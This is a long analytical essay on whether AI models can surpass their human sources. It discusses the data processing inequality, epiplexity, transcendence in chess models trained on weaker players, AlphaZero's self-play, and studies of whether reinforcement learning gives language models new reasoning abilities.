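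Michael Hla attempted something like the 1911 test in a project called Machina Mirabilis, to see whether a model trained on pre-1900 text could arrive at quantum theory and relativity. His model is the GPT-1900 in the table above. The task is harder than the one Hassabis set, because the training text ends before Einstein's first papers on relativity, and the model was far too weak for it. Luo and colleagues recorded a score of 23.9% for GPT-1900 on the harder set of grade-school science questions, about what guessing would give. They also note that it learned to answer questions from text that modern models had written freely. If it produced a sentence that sounded like twentieth-century physics, the idea could have come from that text. So the project can't settle whether a capable model could make these discoveries.

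Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that size is not the main obstacle. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Suppose that every bean in a certain bag is white. In deduction, we know this rule and conclude that a bean from the bag is white. In induction, we draw many beans from the bag, find that they are all white, and conclude that the rule holds. In abduction, we find a surprising white bean on the table and guess that it came from the bag. Abduction can also produce an entirely new rule to explain a surprise, and Zahavy thinks language models cannot make this "jump".

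He argues that induction could not have led to general relativity, because Newton's theory of gravity already fitted the data so well that there was almost no error to learn from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to being pushed matches the pull of gravity on it. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. He thinks a system built to fit data would have added the planet without changing its account of space and time.

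Deduction would not have been enough either, since it works from assumptions and Einstein needed new ones. In 1907 he imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity on the way down. This led him to the equivalence principle, that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Zahavy thinks that Einstein reached the principle by imagining physical sensations, and that a model trained on text has nothing comparable. Zahavy proposes giving AI systems a "world model", a simulated environment with consistent physics in which they can act and see what happens.

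Zahavy concedes that a model could notice that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, conflicts with the field theory of electromagnetism. He thinks a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the final equations of general relativity, and might even have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein for two years after 1913.

These concessions weaken the argument about errors. If a model can find a contradiction between two theories, that contradiction can prompt a search for a new theory even when the data fit. Einstein had no error signal from the data either, so its absence can't by itself make the discovery impossible. Zahavy's remaining claim is that text alone can't supply the right kind of imagination. He supports it mostly with Einstein's descriptions of his own thinking and with examples of models that learned shortcuts instead of physical laws.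 This evidence makes the claim a reasonable conjecture about the models he had in mind, but it falls well short of proving that no language model could make the discovery. He also expects new mathematics to need such imaginative jumps, which is harder to defend after AI systems proved several famous open conjectures in 2026.

The 1911 cutoff is also too late to test Zahavy's argument, and should be 1906. Einstein published the equivalence principle in a review article he wrote in 1907, and returned to it in a 1911 paper. A complete library from the end of 1911 would contain both. A model trained on it would start with the idea that Zahavy considers the real jump, and would mainly have to supply the mathematical work that he thinks a model could do.

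Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, reach a similar view from the record of AI in physics. They sort discoveries into new solutions, new equations, and new mathematical frameworks such as calculus or field theory. They list AI examples of the first two, including weather forecasts and a formula for the concentration of dark matter, but put a question mark under the third. They attribute this partly to incentives, because developers have mostly built systems to predict accurately rather than to find simple principles. If so, the lack of new frameworks may reflect developers' goals as much as the limits of AI.

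### Worse text from the same society

Simons warns about a future decline, in which people with modern knowledge would write worse text, not return to the writing of 1913. The "brain rot" study by Xing and colleagues, described above, tests this more directly than models trained only on old writing do. Further training on short, popular Twitter posts lowered Llama 3's score on a science test more than training on long posts that nobody had shared or liked.

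The damage grew with the share of popular posts in the mixture. The science score fell from 72.1 with no popular posts to 71.2 at 20%, 69.3 at 50%, 64.1 at 80% and 57.2 at 100%. The models also got worse at using long documents. In one task that required tracking the values of variables through a long text, the score fell from 86.3 with no popular posts to 22.4 with only popular posts. It took only about 1.2 million tokens of text to disturb a finished model this way.

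Xing and colleagues also defined junk by content, using a GPT model to pick out posts with superficial topics or attention-grabbing language. This junk did less harm, lowering the science score from 76.6 to 67.7 when it made up the whole mixture. The harm to the science score disappeared when better posts made up a fifth of the mixture.

When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, models trained on the popular posts scored 16.6 points lower in science than models trained on the ignored ones. Selecting by length alone produced a difference of 10 points. This is about the best experimental support Simons has, because it suggests that what a model learns from a text is related to how people responded to it, and not just to its length.

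In most of its failures on the science test, the model answered without working through the problem first. It may have learned to reply briefly from brief posts while keeping its underlying ability. Asking the damaged model to criticize and correct its own answers raised its error rate. After six rounds of criticism from a stronger model, however, it skipped steps about as rarely as the original model did. So some of the ability was probably still there, but the damaged model could not recover it without help.

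Retraining repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues gave the damaged model up to 50,000 examples of instructions and responses, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. On the science test, the best repaired versions were still 17.3 points below the original, after an initial loss of 20 points. On long documents, they recovered more than half of the loss but still scored 9 points below the original. A developer with far more data and computing power might do better.

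The good and bad posts were written on the same platform between 2021 and 2023, by members of the same society with the same institutions, which is the most important detail for Simons's theory. The models differed only because the researchers selected different posts for them. A society's average level of conversation could therefore fall without making its models worse, as long as some people kept writing well and developers could find their work. Xing and colleagues suggest using popularity data to help screen out harmful text.

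## Whether a learner can know more than its sources

Premise 2 is the claim that a learner can, in principle, do no more than its sources, so no experiment on a single vintage model can settle it. Ada Lovelace gave an early version of this claim in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote in 1843 that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to perform.

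Lovelace pointed out that the engine could evaluate a formula that nobody had worked out before, provided that people knew the series of operations. One of her examples was the motion of the Moon. Astronomers had published rival calculations of about 295 numbers that describe disturbances in its orbit, and the results agreed exactly for only 101 of them. She expected the engine to remove the errors of calculation. Its users would then learn values that none of them had known, even though they supplied the method.

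Turing (1950) answered Lovelace's objection in the paper that introduced the Turing test. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to credit machines with originality, but did not show that they lacked it. He also doubted that people could meet the same standard, since anyone's "original work" might have grown out of what they were taught. He responded to the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise by saying that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do.

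The reply about surprise is weak, since a person who adds up a bill carelessly may also be surprised by the right total. Turing's better point concerns why people expect no surprises. They assume that a mind that has a fact also has all its consequences at once, and so they see "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences". This is plainly a mistake. Anyone who can multiply knows enough to find the factors of 8,051, but few people could name them without some work. (They are 83 and 97.)

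Later in the paper, Turing compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. He thought that most human minds produce, on average, less than one idea in reply to each idea they receive, but that a few produce a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same. He admitted that this was an image and not an argument, but it illustrates the issue, because premise 2 implies that the effect of whatever people put into a machine must eventually die away.

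### What processing cannot add

The modern counterpart of Lovelace's remark is a theorem, the data processing inequality. Let W be the state of the world, H the texts that people have written about it, and M a model that learns about the world only from those texts. Then

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;H).

I(A;B) is the mutual information between A and B, which measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A on average. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. In words, the model can't contain more information about the world than the texts do.

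Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a witness writes down the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. The toss has one bit of uncertainty, and the note removes about 0.53 of it. A model that reads the note perfectly gets all 0.53 bits, which is the most any reader can get from it. A model that misreads one note in ten gets only about 0.32 bits.

The proof is short. The texts and the model together provide a certain amount of information about the world, and one can add it up in either order:

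I(W;H) + I(W;M|H) = I(W;M) + I(W;H|M).

The vertical bar means "for someone who already has", so I(W;M|H) is what someone who already has the texts can still learn about the world from the model. It is zero because the model learned about the world only through the texts. I(W;H|M) can't be negative, so I(W;H) is at least as large as I(W;M). The two are equal only if the model has kept all the information the texts contain about the world. In lecture notes for a Duke University course, Xie sums up the theorem as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

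For some facts, this is a real limit. If a merchant tossed a coin in 1750 and told nobody the result, no model, however large, will learn it from the archives. The result is a contingent fact, one that could have been otherwise, and nothing in the texts depends on it. The buried treasure in the earlier illustration of Dembski's law is similar, since general knowledge does not reveal where a particular person dug a hole. But many facts that nobody wrote down do leave traces. A harbour's ledgers may show that a storm kept the ships in port for a week, even if no one described the storm.

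The inequality does not limit what a model can work out from what people already know, because mutual information does not measure the effort of calculation. The factors of 8,051, for example, follow from the rules of arithmetic, so by this measure they were never uncertain. Both sides of the inequality are zero for such a fact, whether or not anyone has calculated it. A model that proves a new theorem from known axioms therefore doesn't exceed the limit.

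The gas laser that Collins studied shows how close the two kinds of fact can be. The wire to its top electrode had to be short, but this wasn't in any article. The laser needed a very fast discharge, and a long wire slows a surge of current, for reasons found in any textbook on electricity. A good enough physicist or model might therefore have worked out the requirement from the published circuit, but not which laboratories had already discovered it.

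The limit also applies to all the texts together, not to each author, since H stands for everything the model learned from. The inequality therefore allows the model to know far more than any one person. Suppose ten people each write down a different digit of a ten-digit number, along with its position. A model that reads all ten notes knows the whole number, though none of the ten people did.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the model has no other source of information about the world. If the model also learns from a telescope's readings D, the limit becomes I(W;H,D), the information about the world in the texts and readings together. Even if people built the telescope, they need not have known what it would show. A model that can run experiments can therefore learn contingent facts that no person has recorded.

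### Structure that takes work to find

Classical information theory can't easily describe what a learner gains by calculation, because it ignores the computation required. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that accounts for it. They start from three statements that classical theory supports but experience seems to contradict. The first is that a deterministic process can't add information, although mathematicians learn a great deal by reasoning from axioms. The second is that the order of data doesn't affect how much information it contains, although language models predict English better from left to right than backwards. The third, which is close to premise 2, is that a model trained to predict data can at best match the process that produced it.

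Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing time can find in a body of data. Let X be the data and T the time limit. Among all programs P that can run within the limit and assign probabilities to possible data, choose the program P* that makes the following total as small as possible:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data, and E means the average over the data that might arise. The second term is the number of bits needed to record the data with the help of the program's predictions. A longer program is worth having only if it saves more bits in the second term than it adds in the first. Then

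S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity. H_T (unrelated to the texts H above) is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to a learner with this much time. A string of alternating zeros and ones has little of either, since a very short program predicts it perfectly. A long string of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing to learn beyond the fact that the tosses are random. English text has a lot of both.

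The time limit matters because the same data can look random to one observer and orderly to another. In 1950, Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. They followed a fixed rule but looked random to anyone without the program.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of a neural network. The penalty for each prediction, called the loss, usually falls as training goes on. The estimate is

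S ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)],

where Z_i is the i-th piece of training data, P_i is the network just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the finished network. Suppose the losses on four pieces are 5, 3, 2.5 and 2 bits, and the finished network would have a loss of 2 bits on each. The estimate is 3 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 4.5 bits. On a graph, this is roughly the area between the loss curve and its final level. The area is small for trivial data, where the loss drops at once, and for noise, where it never drops. It is large when the network keeps learning for a long time.

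This quick estimate is not rigorous. A slower, more careful method trains one network on another's output and adds up the differences between their predictions. The quick estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets in much the same order.

The clearest experiments use cellular automata. A row of cells, each either on or off, changes step by step under one of 256 possible rules, and each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues ran three of these rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, and trained networks to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, which the networks learned almost at once. Rule 30 produces apparent chaos, and the networks learned nothing. Rule 54 produces a mixture of order and disorder. On this rule the networks kept improving with more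 computing power, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three programs are about equally short and take equally long to run, but only rule 54 produced much that a network could learn.

A network with enough computing power can do without some of this structure. In a version of the rule 54 experiment with 64 steps, Finzi and colleagues let some networks write out intermediate rows. Above a certain amount of computing power, these networks suddenly did better than the others, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. The measured epiplexity then dropped sharply. Networks with less power had to learn which larger patterns move across the row and what happens when they collide. These patterns aren't part of the rule, but a learner without the computing power to simulate every step needs them.

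Chess is similar. Its rules fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program could find perfect play by following every possible game to its end, but this would take impossibly long. A player with limited time needs to know about openings, tactics and the value of the pieces. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, needed networks with tens of millions of parameters to hold this kind of knowledge.

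Another experiment bears more directly on imitation. A program produced sequences of eight symbols from a table giving the probability that each symbol would follow each other one. A network received the sequence and only part of the table. It learned to estimate the missing entries from the sequence, a skill the program never used because it had the whole table. The network's final loss matched the theoretical optimum. Finzi and colleagues quote a similar example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story, a model has to solve the crime from the clues, but the author may have chosen the murderer first.

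The order of the data can also affect what a network learns. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same human chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position before the moves. The second format is harder to predict, because the network has to work out how the players reached the position, and it had the higher epiplexity. After brief further training, networks that had learned from the second format did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging who was ahead.

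Only part of this has been proved. Finzi and colleagues show that a short deterministic program can greatly increase the apparent randomness of data, if secure pseudorandom generators exist, which nobody has proved. But a model can't learn from apparent randomness, and their theorem about structure is much weaker. It shows, under a similar assumption, that data exist whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, and a logarithm grows very slowly. They think it likely, but have not proved, that the best predictor of some data can be arbitrarily larger than the program that produced the data. So the evidence that computation creates a great deal of learnable structure comes mainly from experiments with small networks.

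Epiplexity also measures how much structure a model finds, not whether that structure is true or useful. A long, consistent fantasy saga might have high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues themselves warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular new task. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) described the idea that it helps with new tasks in general as still "largely untested". Two of its authors had also worked on the original paper.

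The researchers trained separate models on five kinds of text, such as Wikipedia and computer code, and compared each text's epiplexity with its model's average score on seven tests. The correlation was 0.88, but it rests on only five data points and was barely significant by the usual standard. They then used epiplexity to choose training data for models with 1.3 billion parameters. These models averaged 43.3% on a set of tests, against 42.8% with the best rival method and 42.2% with no selection. Because the gain is small, epiplexity supports the claim that computation can produce learnable structure better than it predicts how useful that structure will be.

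### How a model can beat everyone it imitates

A model that only imitates people could still do better than the best of them, because a crowd can be right more often than any of its members. The case for a ceiling does seem stronger for such a model, since in pretraining it reduces its loss by matching what people write, including their mistakes.

Suppose three judges each choose between two verdicts, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, although no judge knows more than before. With five judges the figure rises to 83.7%. But if each judge were right less than half the time, the majority would be right less often than a single judge.

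Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, show how a language model can take such a vote without anyone designing it to do so. If k experts contribute equally to the training data, a model that fits the data perfectly learns the average of their behaviour:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) [f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)],

where f_i(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. If two of the three judges would say "guilty" in a given case, the model gives that verdict a probability of two thirds. When it picks its answers with these probabilities, it is right 70% of the time, like the judges. In this setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can never beat the best expert.

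The result changes if the user lowers the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable answers. Near zero, the model almost always gives the most probable answer, which in this case is "guilty", and its accuracy over many cases rises to the majority's 78.4%. The method can even work with one expert. If the expert usually knows the answer but sometimes slips at random, the right answer is still the most probable, so a model that always gives the most probable answer avoids the slips.

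Zhang and colleagues call this effect transcendence, and they demonstrated it with chess. They trained small models on games from the website Lichess, keeping only games by players rated below a chosen limit. The models saw the moves as text, without the rules, a board or the players' ratings. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength. If it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

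At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Zhang and colleagues put the first more exactly at about 1450. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent can expect to score about 93%. The ratings are somewhat uncertain, since Zhang and colleagues had to estimate Stockfish's own rating from games against programs that imitate people, but that uncertainty is too small to explain a gain of this size.

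Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the explanation that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes. Lowering the temperature also raised the share of the model's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%.

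The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They found that the stronger players' moves varied less, at least in positions common enough to compare. Voting helps only when each voter's mistakes tend to be ones that another voter avoids. They also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

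A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested other ways of combining what people know. The researchers built a large network of facts about invented people and places, so that no model could have seen them before, and had simulated experts write about them. When each of 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of the questions correctly. This is consistent with the rule about judges who are usually wrong, because these questions had many possible wrong answers and the experts' errors were scattered among them. About 20 experts would agree on the right answer, while few would agree on any wrong one.

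In a second test, the experts specialized. Each got only 1% or 10% of the facts right, but wrote mostly about subjects they knew. With enough experts, the model's answers were almost perfect. Most experts didn't have to hold the correct view, because those who would be wrong about a subject seldom wrote about it. The method would fail on subjects where the least knowledgeable people write the most.

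The hardest test required facts that no expert had. For example, if one expert knew who directed a film and another knew where that director was born, the model had to name the birthplace of the film's director. It answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it could first write down the intermediate step, here the director's name, it answered more than 60% correctly. So the model could combine facts into an answer that none of its sources could have given, though it often failed even when it had both facts. Abreu and colleagues note that their experiments do not cover the discovery of entirely new skills.

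### Mistakes that everyone makes

All these gains come from differences between the sources. Suppose each of the three judges is still right 70% of the time, but in 20% of cases they all make the same mistake because they learned from the same bad textbook. Each judge must then be right in 87.5% of the other cases, since 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. The majority is now right in 76.6% of all cases, instead of 78.4%. Adding more judges with the same training can raise this towards 80% but never beyond it.

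Biologists made a mistake of this kind. From the 1920s until 1956, textbooks gave the number of human chromosomes as 48 instead of 46. A model trained on the textbooks of 1950 would have learned the wrong number, and more textbooks would only have made it more confident. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan corrected the figure by counting again with better methods. In terms of the data processing inequality, they collected new data from W instead of processing H again.

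Some shared mistakes are easier to escape. If everybody believes a false theorem, a model could find the error by checking the proof, and if a common belief conflicts with published measurements, a model could notice the conflict. But the model would have to reason about the evidence, because a vote of any size would not reveal these mistakes.

### Which ceiling remains

Researchers who describe a ceiling on AI sometimes mean a practical limit. *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford thesis (Yang, 2026), describes today's models as "fundamentally capped by their human creators" for three reasons: models learn inefficiently from small collections of specialist text, their training relies on a finite amount of human data (an example of supply dependence), and developers use only the learning algorithms that human researchers can find. None of them implies that a model can never do more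 than its sources could, and Yang tries to loosen these limits with synthetic data and automated searches for better algorithms.

A model can't learn a contingent fact that left no trace in anything it learned from, and neither could a person in the same position. But a model can outperform the people it imitates, as the chess experiment showed. It can also reach conclusions that none of them had drawn. Information theory doesn't rule this out, and AI systems did it in 2026 when they proved open conjectures. How far a model can go in that kind of work depends on its computing power and on whether it can tell a correct conclusion from a plausible mistake.

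## Learning from games, proofs and programs instead of human examples

A learner that can test its own answers doesn't need human examples of correct ones. It can propose an answer, check it with a verifier, and adjust its parameters to make answers like the successful ones more likely, so its proposals improve slightly with each round. Board games were the first clear test of this method because their rules determine who has won.

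### Go and chess without human games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, began by learning to predict the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games.

The program's neural network takes a board position, gives each possible move a probability p, and makes an estimate v of the game's outcome. Its parameters start out random, so at first both are worthless. To choose a move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations. It follows moves that the network rates as likely or that did well in earlier simulations, and it uses the network to evaluate the new positions it reaches. The share of simulations that tried each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually much better than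 p. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then changes the network's parameters to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where the sum runs over the possible moves. (The full formula has a small extra term that keeps the parameters from growing too large.) The first part is small when the network predicted the winner, and the second when its move probabilities match those of the search. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle starts again.

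The search keeps this from being circular, because the network always had a much better player to learn from, namely itself with time to look ahead. In a later and larger version, the network had a rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten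 leading professionals 60–0 online. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored variations that the professionals had not known. It learned ladders only late in its training, although human beginners learn this kind of capturing sequence early.

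Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In chess it outperformed Stockfish, a champion program with features designed by human experts, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. During training, with no human games to learn from, it also found and regularly played each of the twelve most popular human openings, which people had worked out over generations.

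People still gave AlphaZero the rules and made winning the goal. They also designed the network and the learning algorithm, and provided some 5,000 specialized chips to generate the games. But they gave it no advice on how to play well. Finzi and colleagues treat the knowledge in AlphaZero's parameters as an example of what computation can create.

AlphaZero refutes ceiling dependence for these games, and it needed no new human games. It did depend on people for its design and its standard of success, which was a set of rules that nobody had to interpret during training.

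### Why language models don't start from zero

No one has built a useful language model without starting from human text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model has so many possible outputs that a random one would almost never earn a reward. Suppose a model chooses among 100,000 tokens and the right answer is ten tokens long. A random model would produce it about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. In Go, by contrast, even random play produces a winner in every game, so a program can learn from the start. Language models are therefore trained on human text first and with reinforcement learning afterwards.

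In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores each attempt by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests, as with the sixteen sorting functions described earlier. People usually still have to write or collect the problems.

Some systems also set their own problems. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero. In Absolute Zero, a model invents three kinds of small programming tasks, and a computer checks the answers by running the code. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, the model might have to give the output for the input 4, find an input that produces 9, or write the program after seeing that 1 becomes 3 and 4 becomes 9.

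R-Zero rewards the model for setting tasks at the edge of what it can solve. It has no outside check and treats the model's most common answer to each task as correct. Like any majority vote, this would reinforce mistakes the model makes consistently.

The "zero" in these names means that people supply no tasks or answers at this stage of training. Unlike AlphaZero, both systems start from a pretrained model, which has already learned to program from human code and to do arithmetic from human textbooks.

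### New ability or better aim?

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using what it learned in pretraining. They usually test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. A low score on the first attempt can therefore considerably understate the model's ability.

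Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate across the two problems has risen from 15.5% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve A and would have a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model would solve only A.

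In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt or a few, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts on one set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained counterpart. The base models also gave reasonably high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets an upper limit on what such training can achieve.

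A model can sometimes guess a right answer. Yue and colleagues' tests included the American competition AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems given 256 attempts at each. They therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 school problems that the base model rarely solved. Guessing can't explain that result, and it is unlikely to explain the programming results, because the code had to pass every test.

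Other experiments support them. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports large gains in mathematics from training on a single problem, which could hardly have taught the model much mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each, although longer training did produce a modest gain in reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) overstates its evidence by calling it "decisive". With 64 attempts, the share of problems solved fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after training, a difference of one problem out of 30.

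The best reply to Yue and colleagues comes from tasks that the base model never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted a 2010 computer game in which players build machines to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of their test problems in 128 attempts. Ordinary training also failed because every attempt scored 0.

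Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and switched to all-or-nothing scoring after about 100 steps. For about another 450 steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems. Then its success rate jumped, and it went on to solve all of them. In related experiments, trained models did fairly well on harder versions of familiar tasks and on new combinations of them, but badly on tasks that called for an unconventional approach. The model discovered how to solve the problems, but people had devised the partial credit that made this possible.

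In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models 20 worked solutions from a teacher model in each of three rounds, for problems at or just beyond the edge of the five models' ability. On competition mathematics, this raised the share of problems solved in 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The new methods came from the teacher, and reinforcement learning made them reliable.

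It is hard to tell what is new in a model when nobody has fully examined its pretraining data, so Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on invented rules for rewriting strings of letters. In pretraining, the model saw only single steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". Reinforcement learning then rewarded it only for reducing long strings to the right single letter. The hardest problems took too many single steps to fit within the model's output limit. The base model solved none of these in 1,024 attempts each, but after reinforcement learning it often solved them within 16.

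Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step, so they know how the model did this. It had learned to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused these shortcuts on new problems. It developed them only if its pretraining had included runs of several reductions in a row, and the same number of scattered reductions was not enough.

Similar shortcuts appeared in a language model with 4 billion parameters that simplified logic circuits. None of its examples showed one of these shortcuts and no problem required it, but the model applied it correctly to seven of nine circuits. In both experiments, the hard problems were hard because of the output limit, and the starting models could usually solve shorter problems of the same kind. The evidence that training gave the models a more efficient method is therefore stronger than the evidence that it gave them answers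 they could never have reached. Finding a more efficient method is still a form of learning, as when a mathematician replaces twenty lines of algebra with a lemma.

Training can also improve performance on long tasks for a simpler reason. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and the base model chooses a suitable next step half the time. It is capable of every step, but it will get through all 30 only about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the chance at each step to 95%, the model will finish about one time in five, even though it has only become more reliable at steps it could already take.

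Agents show a similar but less simple pattern. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested models that act, see the result and act again. The trained models stayed ahead of the base models however many attempts both had. In the two tasks where the researchers could grade single steps, the trained model's choices were on average no better than the base model's, but it was better at recovering from errors. Starting from the same mistake in a programming task, it succeeded 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the base model. With only a few turns, its advantage shrank or disappeared. *KARL* (2026) also reports an advantage over the base model across repeated attempts, for an agent that searches for information. The trained agent's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen.

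The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), it widened a model's range when it came straight after part of pretraining, but when the model had first studied worked solutions to the same questions, it only made the model more reliable. Shen and colleagues trained chess models on human games and then on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred, while on hard ones it brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, along with some wrong ones. How well a model predicted human games before reinforcement learning was a good guide to how well it solved puzzles afterwards. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that the dispute may have no single answer for every starting model.

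Most of this evidence fits the view that pretraining supplies the parts and reinforcement learning can assemble them into something new. This is strong evidence of origin dependence, but it does not establish ceiling dependence, even if Yue and colleagues are right about the models they tested. The limit they report is what the base model can produce in many attempts, not what the people who wrote its training data knew. If one in a thousand of a base model's attempts is a correct proof that nobody has written before, a proof checker can identify it, and training can make such proofs more common.

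### When self-set tasks stop teaching

Systems that set their own tasks usually stop improving after a few rounds, and Liu and colleagues studied why. They divide the work into proposing tasks, solving them and checking the answers, and a single model may do all three. They then used epiplexity, the measure described in the previous section, to estimate how much learnable structure the tasks contained.

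In a small experiment modelled on Absolute Zero, this amount fluctuated widely instead of rising from round to round. The model got worse at solving problems, and the problems it set fell into a few patterns. Other researchers had seen similar failures. The proposer in Absolute Zero tended to set trivial tasks, such as a program that returns its input unchanged, and R-Zero's performance peaked early and then declined.

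A model that writes its own exercises can drift towards ones that are too easy or impossibly hard, and it learns nothing from either. AlphaZero did not have this problem, probably because it couldn't make chess easier. The rules stayed the same, and its opponent improved whenever it did.

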